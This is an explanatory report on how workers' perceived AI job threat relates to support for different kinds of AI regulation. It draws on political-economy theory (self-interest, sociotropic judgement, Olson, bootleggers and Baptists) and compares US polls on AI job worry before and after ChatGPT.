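# Workers' felt exposure to AI and the political coalitions behind AI regulation

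## Felt exposure, kinds of AI regulation, and what theory predicts

Workers in many occupations now use artificial intelligence (AI) or expect their employers to, and some believe it will cost them their jobs. Over the same few years, legislatures have begun to write rules for AI, and pollsters have found wide support for such rules. Political scientists have reason to be careful about concluding from this that frightened workers are the constituency for AI regulation. They have tested similar claims about unemployment and foreign trade for decades, and people's own economic position has usually explained less of their politics than one would guess. Even where opinion does follow from fear, a rule also needs a coalition, meaning a set of groups that press for the same rule, whether or not they want it for the same reason.

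Ruth, an invented worker used here to distinguish the terms, examines claims for a health insurer in Ohio. She reads doctors' notes, checks them against the policy, and writes letters approving or refusing payment.

### Exposure, felt and measured

To estimate how AI might affect Ruth's occupation, a researcher can list its tasks, judge whether AI could do or help with each one, and add up the results. That score is *measured exposure*. Ruth's would be high, since her job is mostly reading and writing documents. Every other claims examiner gets the same score, whatever their employers are planning, and a high score doesn't show whether the software would replace an examiner or make her faster.

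*Felt exposure* is Ruth's own belief that AI will affect her job. She may see AI as a threat (a team shrinks from twelve to four), an opportunity (the software drafts the dull letters and she takes the disputed cases), or both. *Personal job threat* is the negative part, her belief that she may lose her job or some of her hours to AI.

The exposure workers feel can differ from the exposure measured for their occupation, and a survey can record both. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They asked respondents to describe their work, used a language model to sort the descriptions into 513 occupations, and attached published exposure scores to each occupation. They also asked respondents to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their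 own job to automation or AI within five years. Two claims examiners with the same exposure score could answer 5% and 80%, perhaps because the first is about to retire or saw her company's last software project fail.

Ruth may also feel *society-wide job worry*, the concern that AI will cost other people, or the whole economy, jobs. Political scientists call such concern sociotropic. If Ruth retires next year, her personal job threat is close to zero, yet she may expect AI to eliminate the office jobs her children hoped to have. This worry is common. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 66% of the respondents who saw none of the experimental material expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

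*Catastrophic-risk concern* is worry about mass harm from AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 48% of the adults questioned counted AI among the likely causes of human extinction. Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people think about the subject.

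A pessimist may hold all these worries at once, and a single question about how concerned someone is about AI combines them. Some researchers therefore ask about them separately. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and measured both how exposed workers felt to automation and how they thought AI would affect society. Grant, Green and Evans, in *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, made the same distinction in a survey of Britain and the United States, and counted worries about democracy and the national labour market as society-wide.

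### Three things "regulate AI" can mean

Suppose a pollster rings Ruth and asks whether she supports regulating AI, and she says yes. She could have quite different policies in mind.

*Frontier rules* govern the building and release of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They include safety tests before release, outside audits, duties to report incidents, and pauses in development. Most of them would do little to protect Ruth's job. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still read claims well, and her employer may buy a cheap model from two years ago. A pause could protect her job if it started early enough to hold back the models that could do her work.

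*Use rules* govern where and how people may use AI. A state might require a qualified person to review every refusal of a medical claim, or might ban AI therapy. A human-review rule directly affects Ruth because it reserves part of her work for a person. How much it protects her depends on its wording. If "review" can mean one examiner clicking through four hundred refusals a day, most of her colleagues may still lose their jobs.

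*Compensation* helps displaced workers without restricting AI, through longer unemployment benefits, retraining, and perhaps a basic income. Under this policy the insurer can still replace Ruth with AI, but she gets help afterward.

These categories can overlap. A tax on firms that replace workers with machines discourages a use of AI by raising its price, and the government can spend the revenue on benefits, so the tax is partly a use rule and partly compensation. The level of government also matters, because a federal law may displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. Ruth could support a strict federal bill on frontier AI and later find that it had displaced her state's human-review law.

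This limits what a headline figure can show. When Battiston and colleagues asked "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?", 64% of the people who had seen no experimental material said yes. Someone who wanted subsidies for AI firms could also have said yes. Their follow-up question, which listed nine policies, was more informative. The list included minimum wages, unemployment benefits, a universal income, training, tax credits for innovation, a tax on firms that use robots, and the break-up of large technology companies. Only one item directly mentioned rules on AI, and it combined them with rules on social media ("stronger regulations on AI and social media"). Respondents could not use it to support only safety tests on frontier models.

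Other researchers classify AI policies differently. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a news report on one such study, contrasts regulation with "adaptation" policies such as retraining and aid for workers who change industries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, point to choices that any regulator faces: whether to put innovation or safety first, whether to use public oversight or let companies regulate themselves, and whether to set rules nationally or internationally. People who agree that AI needs regulating may disagree on all of these choices.

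Compensation may not satisfy a worker like Ruth. Economists often assume that people work for the money, so a large enough payment would make up for losing a job. Jacobs asked workers how much guaranteed income it would take for them to give up their jobs. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it, and that share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Some workers, then, may want rules that preserve their jobs, whatever compensation they are offered. However, people who thought AI more likely to automate their jobs asked for less money to leave, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Fear of automation may make people accept less, or pessimists may both expect automation and settle for less. Jacobs notes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.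 The choice was also hypothetical, and people may not know what they would do if they were actually offered their salary without having to work.

### Rival accounts of who wants regulation

**Self-interest.** The simplest account is that people want policies that protect their own livelihoods. Trade economists have worked it out in most detail. In one of their models, a worker's view of tariffs depends on whether imports help or hurt people with her skill level; in another, it depends on whether imports help or hurt her industry. Applied to AI, this account implies that workers support regulation more when their own jobs are threatened, and mainly the rules that would protect those jobs. Ruth should want human review of insurance claims and care much less about software that replaces translators. Workers who expect AI to raise their pay should oppose the rules she wants. Frontier rules, apart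 from a pause, should matter little to her.

**Sociotropic judgement.** People may instead judge a policy by what they think it does to the country. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, recounts that before scholars had much survey data, most observers assumed governments lost elections in bad times because voters were short of money themselves. Surveys of individuals then showed that voters' own finances were only weakly related to their votes.

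Mansfield and Mutz (2009), in *Support for Free Trade*, tested the same idea on trade policy, using a telephone survey of Americans in 2004 and an online one in 2007. They recorded each person's occupation, education and industry to work out who stood to gain or lose from trade. They then asked how trade had affected the nation and how it had affected the respondent's family finances. Answers about the nation were spread widely from "helped a lot" to "hurt a lot", while the most common answer about the family was that trade had made no difference. Views of the national effect were among the strongest predictors of support for trade. Skill and industry predicted little, with the partial exception of education, whose effect reflected attitudes to foreigners and other out-groups more than skill.

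Mansfield and Mutz explain this by people's difficulty in connecting their own circumstances to what a government does, not by altruism. People who lose a job seldom blame the government for it, but people who hear that unemployment is rising nationally often blame the government for that, whether or not they have a job. If this explanation is right, Ruth's own prospects affect her policy views less than her belief about what AI is doing to American work, and a dentist whose job is secure but who shares that belief should want the same policies.

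Mansfield and Mutz mention an exception that may matter a good deal for AI. Smokers' views on smoking rules do follow their self-interest, because the rules are simple and their effect on a smoker is obvious. A law requiring a person to review Ruth's claims is rather like a smoking rule. A bill on audits of frontier developers is more like a trade agreement, long and technical, with effects on any one household that are hard to trace. If the pattern carries over, self-interest should affect opinion most on use rules and least on frontier rules, and a survey that asks about "AI regulation" in general will tend to miss that effect.

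Fordham and Kleinberg (2012), in *How Can Economic Interests Influence Support for Free Trade?*, re-examined the same data and raised two objections that apply equally to AI. First, Mansfield and Mutz used one attitude to predict another. If Ruth dislikes AI for some unrelated reason, she may say both that it harms the economy and that the government should restrain it, without either belief causing the other. Second, self-interest can work through groups. Ruth's picture of the national economy comes partly from her colleagues, her neighbours and her union's newsletter, if she has a union, so her job shaped that picture before she answered any survey. Mansfield and Mutz themselves observe that union members hear different things about trade than other workers do. A finding that national worry outweighs personal worry therefore does not rule out self-interest, which may have shaped the national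 worry.

**Risk perception.** *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews a third body of work, from psychology, on how people judge hazards. In a typical study, people rate many hazards, from power tools to nuclear reactors, for how risky they are and how strictly the government should control them, and researchers compare those ratings with other features of each hazard. Death rates explain only part of the ratings. People also care whether a hazard could kill many at once, whether those exposed chose it, whether it inspires dread, and whether it threatens later generations. An AI system escaping human control has nearly all of these features, while losing a job has few of them. If fear of severe or uncontrolled harm drives demand for regulation, concern about catastrophic risk should predict support for frontier rules at every level of job threat, and Ruth's occupation should hardly matter.

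*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites earlier surveys in which people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support rules that slow its development. Perceived risk can include fear of unemployment, however, so this finding does not separate worries about jobs from other worries. People's wariness may also predate AI. *What Governs Attitudes Towards AI*, a study of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers on an online master's course, identified individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology as important influences on views of AI. The benefits people saw in AI affected whether they wanted it used, but not their views on how to govern it. This fits poorly with the self-interest account, which predicts that people who expect to gain from AI will oppose regulation. However, the researchers fitted a causal model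 to survey answers, which can show only that the data are consistent with the causal order they assumed.

**Elite cues and party.** Few people have time to study an AI bill, so they may take their view from politicians, commentators or organisations they trust. If so, opinion should remain unsettled until leaders take sides, then divide along party lines. Battiston and colleagues' findings fit this account. Parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI and automation in their platforms or on social media. People also knew little about the technology. Only 24% picked the correct description of how a chatbot works from three options, which is worse than guessing at random. However, PsyPost's article describes research in which people's party already tended to predict their stance on regulating technology.

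Voters on the left tend to favour regulating business of every kind, so a party gap over AI regulation could appear even if nobody were following a leader. To test whether voters take cues from leaders, a researcher has to keep the proposal the same and change who endorses it, or watch whether voters' views shift when a leader changes position.

### From opinion to coalition

Even if the accounts above were settled, and Ruth and most of the country firmly wanted a human-review rule, it might still not be adopted. One reason is *salience*, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. A legislator can ignore a popular rule without losing votes if nobody bases their vote on it.

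Battiston and colleagues found that far more people said they would sign a petition on AI than signed one. They offered survey participants a choice of three petitions on AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample signed the real petition on Change.org when given a link at the end of the survey. That is not trivial for a petition, but these people had just spent a whole survey thinking about AI and had the link in front of them, so the share would surely be smaller outside a survey. The researchers also showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement about AI, which shifted their policy views at the time. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the differences between the groups had gone.

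Organisation can make up for low salience, and some groups organise far more easily than others. Olson (1965) gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action*, which showed that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if every one of them is rational and would gain.

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and, if it succeeds, wins a rule worth $10 million to a group. If the group is five firms of equal size, each stands to gain $2 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $1 million ahead. If the group is a million workers, each stands to gain $10. Ruth's contribution would make almost no difference to the outcome, and she would benefit from the rule whether she paid or not. It therefore makes sense for her to let others pay, and the others reason the same way. Olson added that even small groups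 usually spend less than would serve them best, and that the largest member tends to pay more than its share.

Olson allowed exceptions for large groups that compel their members to contribute or offer something separate that only contributors receive. He thought most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. He also argued that the political strength of large pressure groups is a by-product of their other activities: people join for the services or because they must, and the organisation then has money and staff to lobby with. This is the main reason to expect *occupational lobbies*, organisations that press for the interests of one kind of worker, to matter more in AI politics than their membership figures suggest. A union or professional association does not need to build a movement about AI, because it already collects dues. Some professions also have *occupational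 licensing*, laws that let only people with a state licence do certain work, which gives them an existing legal boundary to defend against software. Ruth's occupation is in a weaker position if it has no union and no licence. The leading AI developers are few and rich, so by Olson's reasoning they are among the groups that can organise most easily, whichever side of a bill they take.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell disputed the point about size in *Paradox of Group Size*. They argued that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, which is why studies often find that big groups do act. A few thousand committed workers out of the million may be enough for a campaign for human review, and a larger group is more likely to contain them. Olson's theory also explains little about people who campaign out of conviction, including many who campaign on catastrophic risk.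 He thought it was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organizations.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, was surprised to learn that the industries affected did not always want to be rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how interested groups and moral campaigners can support the same regulation, using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also like them because they shut down the competition one day a week. Politicians can satisfy both groups while speaking only of morality. Yandle wrote that industry and labour both look to regulators for protection from rivals, new technology and losses that put profits or jobs at risk, and that they are most successful when the same rule appears to address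 a public worry.

For the human-review rule, the Baptists are patients' groups, who think a machine should not refuse anyone medical care, and the bootleggers are Ruth and her colleagues. For frontier rules, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophe. The bootleggers could be a union that gets worker protections added to the bill, or a large developer that can afford audits its smaller rivals cannot.

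The label is unkind and should be used cautiously. Ruth may sincerely believe that patients do better when a person reads their file, and she may be right. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "crude", while noting that scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. A theory that fits so much is hard to refute, since almost any successful law has both a moral case and someone who profits. The wording of the rule is a better test than the membership of the coalition. If the rule requires a competent person to review refusals, the patients' groups got what they wanted, but if the reviewer must belong to Ruth's job classification, the examiners helped shape it.

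### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts of opinion can be true at once. Ruth may fear for her job, the economy and humanity, and also vote as her senator suggests. But the accounts differ in who they predict will support which rules, so different evidence would count against each.

| Account | Who should want regulation most | Which policies | What would count against it |
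|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Workers with high personal job threat | Use rules for their own occupation; compensation | Threatened and secure workers want the same policies |
| Sociotropic judgement | People with high society-wide job worry, whatever their own job | Limits and compensation across the economy | Personal threat predicts support among people equally worried about the country |
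| Risk perception | People who see AI's harms as severe or out of control | Frontier rules | Greater fear of catastrophe leaves demand for rules unchanged |
| Elite cues | Followers of leaders who favour regulation | Whatever those leaders endorse | A change of endorser leaves opinion where it was |

A survey at a single date can fill in the second and third columns. By comparing Ruth with a secure worker who shares her view of the economy, it can statistically separate personal threat from national worry. Fordham and Kleinberg's problem of causal direction remains, since whatever made Ruth worried may also have made her want rules. Repeated polls can also track changes over time. If felt threat jumps after a new AI product appears and demand for regulation does not, fear for jobs is probably not the main cause of that demand, though many other things change in the same months.

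In a *survey experiment*, researchers show randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers, so any difference beyond chance comes from the information. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, had some people read about technology's effect on routine work and others about its effect on white-collar work, to test whether people want regulation more when the threatened jobs resemble their own. Experiments can also rule out explanations. When Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults use generative AI, participants' support for progressive social policy rose but their sense of personal risk did not, so fear for their own jobs is unlikely to explain the change. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can see whether they would,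 for example, give up safety tests in exchange for job protections. Experiments mostly measure opinions stated a few minutes after reading something, and Battiston and colleagues' second survey gives reason to doubt that such effects last.

Opinion data cannot show who wrote a bill. That requires case records such as testimony, lobbying disclosures, successive drafts and votes. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), for example, examined what non-state actors, such as companies and campaign groups, wanted from European AI rules in *AI regulation in the European Union*. Case records can show that a union asked for a clause and that the clause appeared. They are much weaker evidence of whether the clause would have appeared anyway, because legislatures pass few AI laws and nobody can rerun the process without the union. Groups also have reasons to exaggerate their influence to their members and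 to play it down to everyone else.

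## Polls of perceived job threat before and after 2022

Self-interest can explain demand for AI rules only if many workers believe their own jobs are at risk. Pollsters were asking American workers about this more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of workers who felt threatened ranged from 18% to 41% in 2026 polls, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Very few pollsters asked workers the same question before and after ChatGPT's release, so most of these polls can show how common the fear is now but not how much it has grown.

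### Before ChatGPT

The polling company Gallup has the longest series. Every August it telephones a national sample of American adults and asks those with jobs whether they are worried about various problems at work "happening to you, personally, in the near future". Since 2017 these problems have included their job becoming obsolete because of technology. Gallup (2023) reported that 13% of workers worried about this in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2021. It did not ask the question in 2020 or 2022. In the same polls, between 23% and 32% worried about losing benefits.

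In spring 2017, Gallup asked 1,127 workers how likely it was that new technology, automation, AI or robots would eliminate their job. Half, chosen at random, answered for the next five years and the rest for the next 20. The share who thought it very or somewhat likely was 13% over five years and 26% over 20. The margin of error was about five points on each figure, so the longer horizon clearly raised the share and may have doubled it. Of those asked about 20 years, 45% said it was not at all likely.

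People were much more likely to predict job losses for others than for themselves. In the Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), about seven in ten American adults worried about a future in which machines do many of the jobs people do now, but only about three in ten workers thought a machine was likely to do their own job in their lifetime. In that year's Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, roughly seven in ten Europeans agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, but only 44% of those in work thought a machine could do at least part of theirs.

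The two answers can both be right, so the difference between them need not be wishful thinking. If machines eliminate one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs was correct, and so were the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. The answers would be mistaken if most workers thought their own job safer than the average job, but these polls did not ask for that comparison. Workers also know their own jobs in more detail than other people's. Ruth, the claims examiner, knows how much of her week she spends getting missing records from hospitals, but she probably thinks a translator's job consists only of translating.

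A survey from spring 2022 found much more fear. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 people in the American labour force, mainly for an experiment on how information about automation affects political views. Before giving out any information, they asked respondents how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose a job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%.

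That average probability is not comparable with Gallup's 15%, which is a share of workers. The closest equivalent is the 38% of participants who put their risk above half, and that still looks high. The ten-year horizon is part of the explanation. Golin and Rauh also included unemployed people, who estimated their chance of not finding work, and left out everyone over 54. In Gallup's 2023 poll, workers aged 55 and over were the least worried age group, at 14%. The participants came from a survey company's online panel, and some of them may have typed 50 to mean "no idea".

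The headline figure from these answers depends on the cutoff used. Of the participants, 82% put their risk of losing their job above zero, 38% thought they were more likely than not to lose it, and 3% were certain they would.

### Gallup's series after ChatGPT

Gallup next asked its obsolescence question in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and 22% of workers said they were worried. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, this was the only one of six job worries to have risen by a statistically significant amount since the previous poll in August 2021. The rise came almost entirely from college graduates, whose share went from 8% to 20%, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24%. Graduates tend to do the reading and writing that a chatbot can attempt, so this pattern points more to ChatGPT than to a general loss of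 confidence in the economy. The evidence is still circumstantial, because something else could have caused the rise during the two years between polls.

The share of workers worried about losing their jobs to technology was 20% in 2025, slightly below the 2023 figure but well within sampling error of it. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported 27% for August 2026, up seven points in a year. That is high by Gallup's past figures on job worries. In the five years after the 2008 financial crisis, between 26% and 31% of workers worried that their employer would lay them off.

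Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, but only 507 had jobs, so the margin of error for workers is up to six points. If the 2025 poll reached about as many workers, the seven-point rise since then is borderline significant by the conventional statistical standard. The longer rise, from 13% to 27%, is far too large to be chance.

Gallup made two small changes to its method over the period. In 2017 it asked about jobs becoming "obsolete or unnecessary", which is slightly broader than the later wording. This could only have raised that year's figure, so the growth since then may be a little larger than it looks. By 2026 Gallup was also adjusting its sample to match the country's mix of party supporters, an adjustment its 2023 method statement did not list. This probably matters little, since the share of workers who were worried in 2023 was 21% among both Republicans and Democrats and 24%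 among independents.

The rise in worry since 2023 also came mainly from graduates. Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the August poll, gives 29% for college graduates and 25% for other workers, up nine points and one point since 2023. Each group contains a few hundred people at most, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but graduates were much less worried than other workers in 2021 and are now at least as worried.

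### Why polls taken in 2026 disagree

At least four other polls put a question about people's own jobs to Americans at around the same time.

In February 2026, Gallup used its separate, much larger survey of employees to repeat a question much like its five-year one from 2017. About 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. In March, Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete, and found 10% very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

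*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 41% of employed people surveyed by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or see their hours reduced due to AI. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* reports that 23% of adults surveyed around New Year were concerned about AI taking their job during 2026.

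Verasight's 23% is a share of all adults, including the 28% who said they did not work. Excluding them gives 32%, which can be compared with the other polls' figures. The same conversion explains a discrepancy in Annenberg's results. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's table of raw results, shows 28% of adults worried, but 30% were not working. Dividing by the 68% who were workers gives 41%. Both figures are accurate, the first for all adults and the second for workers.

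| Poll | What workers judged | Period | Share of workers | Of these, "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatestLY, on Gallup's employee survey, February 2026 | How likely technology is to eliminate their job | Five years | 18% | not reported |
| Saad, on Gallup's August 2026 poll | Worried or not that technology will make their job obsolete | "Near future" | 27% | not asked |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | How concerned they are that AI may make their job obsolete | None given | 30% | 10% |
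| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | How concerned they are about AI taking their job | During 2026 | 32% | 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | How worried they are about losing their job or hours to AI | None given | 41% | 15% |

The same beliefs can put a worker in some polls' totals and not in others. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the insurer she works for will eliminate her job within five years. She feels safe until next year and expects the company to cut her hours first. In Gallup's employee survey, she would call losing her job unlikely, so Gallup would leave her out of its 18%. Verasight would probably leave her out too. Quinnipiac would count her if she called herself somewhat concerned, as most people facing those odds probably would. Annenberg would count her for the expected cut in hours alone. On Gallup's August question,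 she would have to decide whether five years is "the near future".

Differences in time horizon cannot be the main reason for the spread. Gallup's 2017 experiment showed that a longer period produces a larger share, so the five-year limit must hold Gallup's 18% down somewhat. But Verasight asked about only one year and got 32%. Any job lost to AI in 2026 is also lost within five years, so if both polls had measured what workers expected, the five-year share would be at least as large as the one-year share.

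The better explanation is that people can worry about things they think are unlikely. A worker with a mortgage may be quite concerned about a 5% chance of losing her job and still say the loss is unlikely. Answers about worry reflect both how bad the loss would be and how likely it is, and every poll in the table except Gallup's employee survey asked about worry or concern.

Even fewer workers say they expect AI to replace their job. In June 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people who had jobs or wanted one, for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy organisation. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* reports that 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected AI to replace their job. The two-thirds in the headline agreed with a much broader statement, that AI would make life worse for workers by eliminating jobs and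 putting more pressure on those who remain.

**Job loss and shorter hours.** The Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls are the closest match in the table. They were conducted within weeks of each other, both asked about AI rather than technology in general, and both offered four answers from "very" to "not at all". Yet their results differ by 11 points, more than sampling error explains, given a margin of a little over four points on each. The most obvious difference is that Annenberg asked about shorter hours as well as job loss.

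Gallup's 2023 poll gives an idea of how much combining layoffs and cuts in hours in one question could raise the result. It asked about them separately, without mentioning AI, and found that 20% of workers worried about a layoff and 19% about a cut in hours. A combined question would surely have produced a figure between about 20%, if the same people had both worries, and 39%, if nobody had both.

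The hours probably do not account for all 11 points. Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers, while Annenberg's survey was mostly online, where people may admit to worry more readily. The word "obsolete" also sets a higher bar than losing a job, since Ruth's insurer could lay her off while claims examining continued elsewhere. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to ask each version of the question to a random half of one sample, as Gallup did with its time horizons. These differences do not make 41% an exaggeration, because a worker who loses ten hours a week loses a quarter of a full-time wage and has as much reason as anyone to want rules on AI.

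Gallup asks about technology and Quinnipiac about AI, but the difference in wording seems to matter little. The share of workers who perceived a threat to their jobs was 22% in Gallup's poll and 24% in Quinnipiac's in 2023, 20% and 21% in 2025, and 27% and 30% in 2026. Either most workers now think of AI when they hear "technology" in this context, or some other difference between the polls happens to cancel out the effect of the wording.

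The share of workers who are very worried, in the last column of the table, varies less in absolute terms than the total beside it. In the three polls that offered "very worried" or "very concerned" as an answer, 10% to 15% of workers chose it. Differences in question wording change how many mildly worried people are counted in the total. The very worried share is probably more useful than the total for predicting who might write to a legislator about AI.

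Headlines often blur people's fear for their own jobs with worry about jobs across society. The American Bazaar titled its June 2026 story on a Reuters/Ipsos poll *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, which could mean either. *Poll*, a story from the same month by the radio station AM 1460 The Answer, covers a survey of 2,585 registered voters in which 70% were concerned. The story describes this as concern about AI replacing people at their own work, but the title of its chart refers to AI replacing workers in general. The general meaning fits the results better, because about 26% of voters said they were not concerned, leaving roughly 4% who gave no answer either way. A sample of voters contains many retired people, and far more of them would have given no answer if the question had been about their own jobs.

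### What has changed since ChatGPT

To show that ChatGPT's arrival changed how threatened workers feel, a pollster must ask the same question of the same kind of sample before and after November 2022. Gallup's obsolescence series does this. Quinnipiac's series began in May 2023, so it can show change only since then. In both series, worry dipped slightly and then jumped. Quinnipiac's figure went from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Gallup's seven-point rise is borderline, but it is much more believable because a second pollster found the jump with a different question.

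Annenberg, Verasight and Ipsos each provide a single reading, so none of them can show change. The Ipsos poll may become a series, since it is the first release from a yearlong study of workers' attitudes to AI. Golin and Rauh's survey provides a baseline from a few months before ChatGPT, but to measure change since then, someone would have to repeat their question with a similar panel.

The share of workers who told Gallup they expected to lose their jobs to a machine within five years was 13% in 2017, 15% in 2025 and 18% in February 2026. The 2017 figure comes from a telephone poll of 551 workers, while WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) gives the size of the later employee survey as 23,717, so the 2017 figure is only loosely comparable with the later ones. The later samples are large enough that the three-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is almost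 certainly real. Taken at face value, the series suggests that workers' expectations of losing their jobs within five years hardly changed between 2017 and 2025, while the share worried about obsolescence rose from 13% to 20%. ChatGPT may have made losing a job to a machine easier to imagine without making many people think it would happen soon.

The job market is a rival explanation for the jump in 2025–26. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) on the August Gallup poll, gives the share worried about a layoff as 24%. That share has risen four points since 2023, while the share worried about obsolescence has risen five. Some workers may simply have become more anxious about their jobs in general.

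Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, describe a Pew series on a related worry, that people who want to work cannot find jobs. The share of adults very concerned about this rose from 27% in July 2022 to 48% in October 2026, and Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be part of the reason. The timing only weakly supports this. Concern was still at 27% in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the largest increase, from 31% to 40%, came between January and September 2024, when workers polled by Gallup and Quinnipiac were not growing more worried about their own jobs.

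Brown and Rothschild also report that layoffs are historically low while hiring is weak. Filings for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, yet Americans put their chance of finding work within three months of losing a job at only 46%. A slow job market could raise fear of AI even without any change in AI. Ruth may see the same risk of her employer replacing her as she did two years ago, yet worry more because she doubts anyone else would hire her.

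### Own jobs and everyone's jobs

Worry about AI's effect on jobs across society was already high, and it has also grown. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults surveyed by Pew in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the 2026 survey, 5% expected more jobs.

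Quinnipiac is the best source for comparing worry about jobs in general with worry about one's own job, because it asked about both in the same polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, while the share of workers concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. The gap widened from 35 points to 40, but the second figure also rose slightly as a proportion of the first, from about 38% to 43%. Each poll figure has a sampling error of three or four points, so neither change means much, and the safest reading is that the two worries rose together.

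The gap remains when the comparison is limited to workers. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. Most workers who think AI will shrink the job market are therefore not concerned that it will make their own job obsolete, much as in 2017.

The Quinnipiac polls also give a rough idea of how much personal job threat can have to do with demand for regulation. The share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% over the same eleven months, a smaller rise than in either job worry, though it had less room to grow. Somewhat under two-thirds of adults have jobs, so the 30% of workers who feared for theirs made up about a fifth of all adults. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, they would be only about a quarter of the people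 who did. The upper limit is higher with Annenberg's broader question about jobs or hours. In that poll, 28% of all adults were worried and 65% said the government had done too little, so worried workers could be at most about two-fifths of those who wanted more.

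## Which workers feel exposed, and their politics

American factory towns that lost jobs to robots and imports swung to Donald Trump in 2016. Whether AI has a similar political effect depends partly on whose work it can do, and by the usual measures, the workers most exposed to AI are a very different group.

### How researchers score an occupation

Many later studies borrow their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), three of whom worked at OpenAI. They began with O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs to finish a task without making the result worse. They marked a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone would do this, as exposed with tools if it would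 take extra software built around the model, and as unexposed otherwise.

An occupation's main score is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed plus half the share that are exposed with tools, with core tasks counted double. Suppose Ruth's job has five core tasks. A chatbot alone could help her with two of them, summarising doctors' notes and drafting letters. With the right software, it could also do two more, checking claims against the policy and logging decisions in the insurer's system. It couldn't do the fifth, calming an angry policyholder on the telephone. Her occupation would score 40% plus half of 40%, or 60%. The weighting matters a good deal, since the score would be 40% if only the chatbot tasks counted and 80% if the tool-dependent tasks counted in full.

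On the main score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Scores rose with pay and, up to a point, with training. O*NET sorts occupations into five levels by how much preparation they need. The share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed was zero at the lowest level, 6% at the second, 35% at the fourth and 26% at the top.

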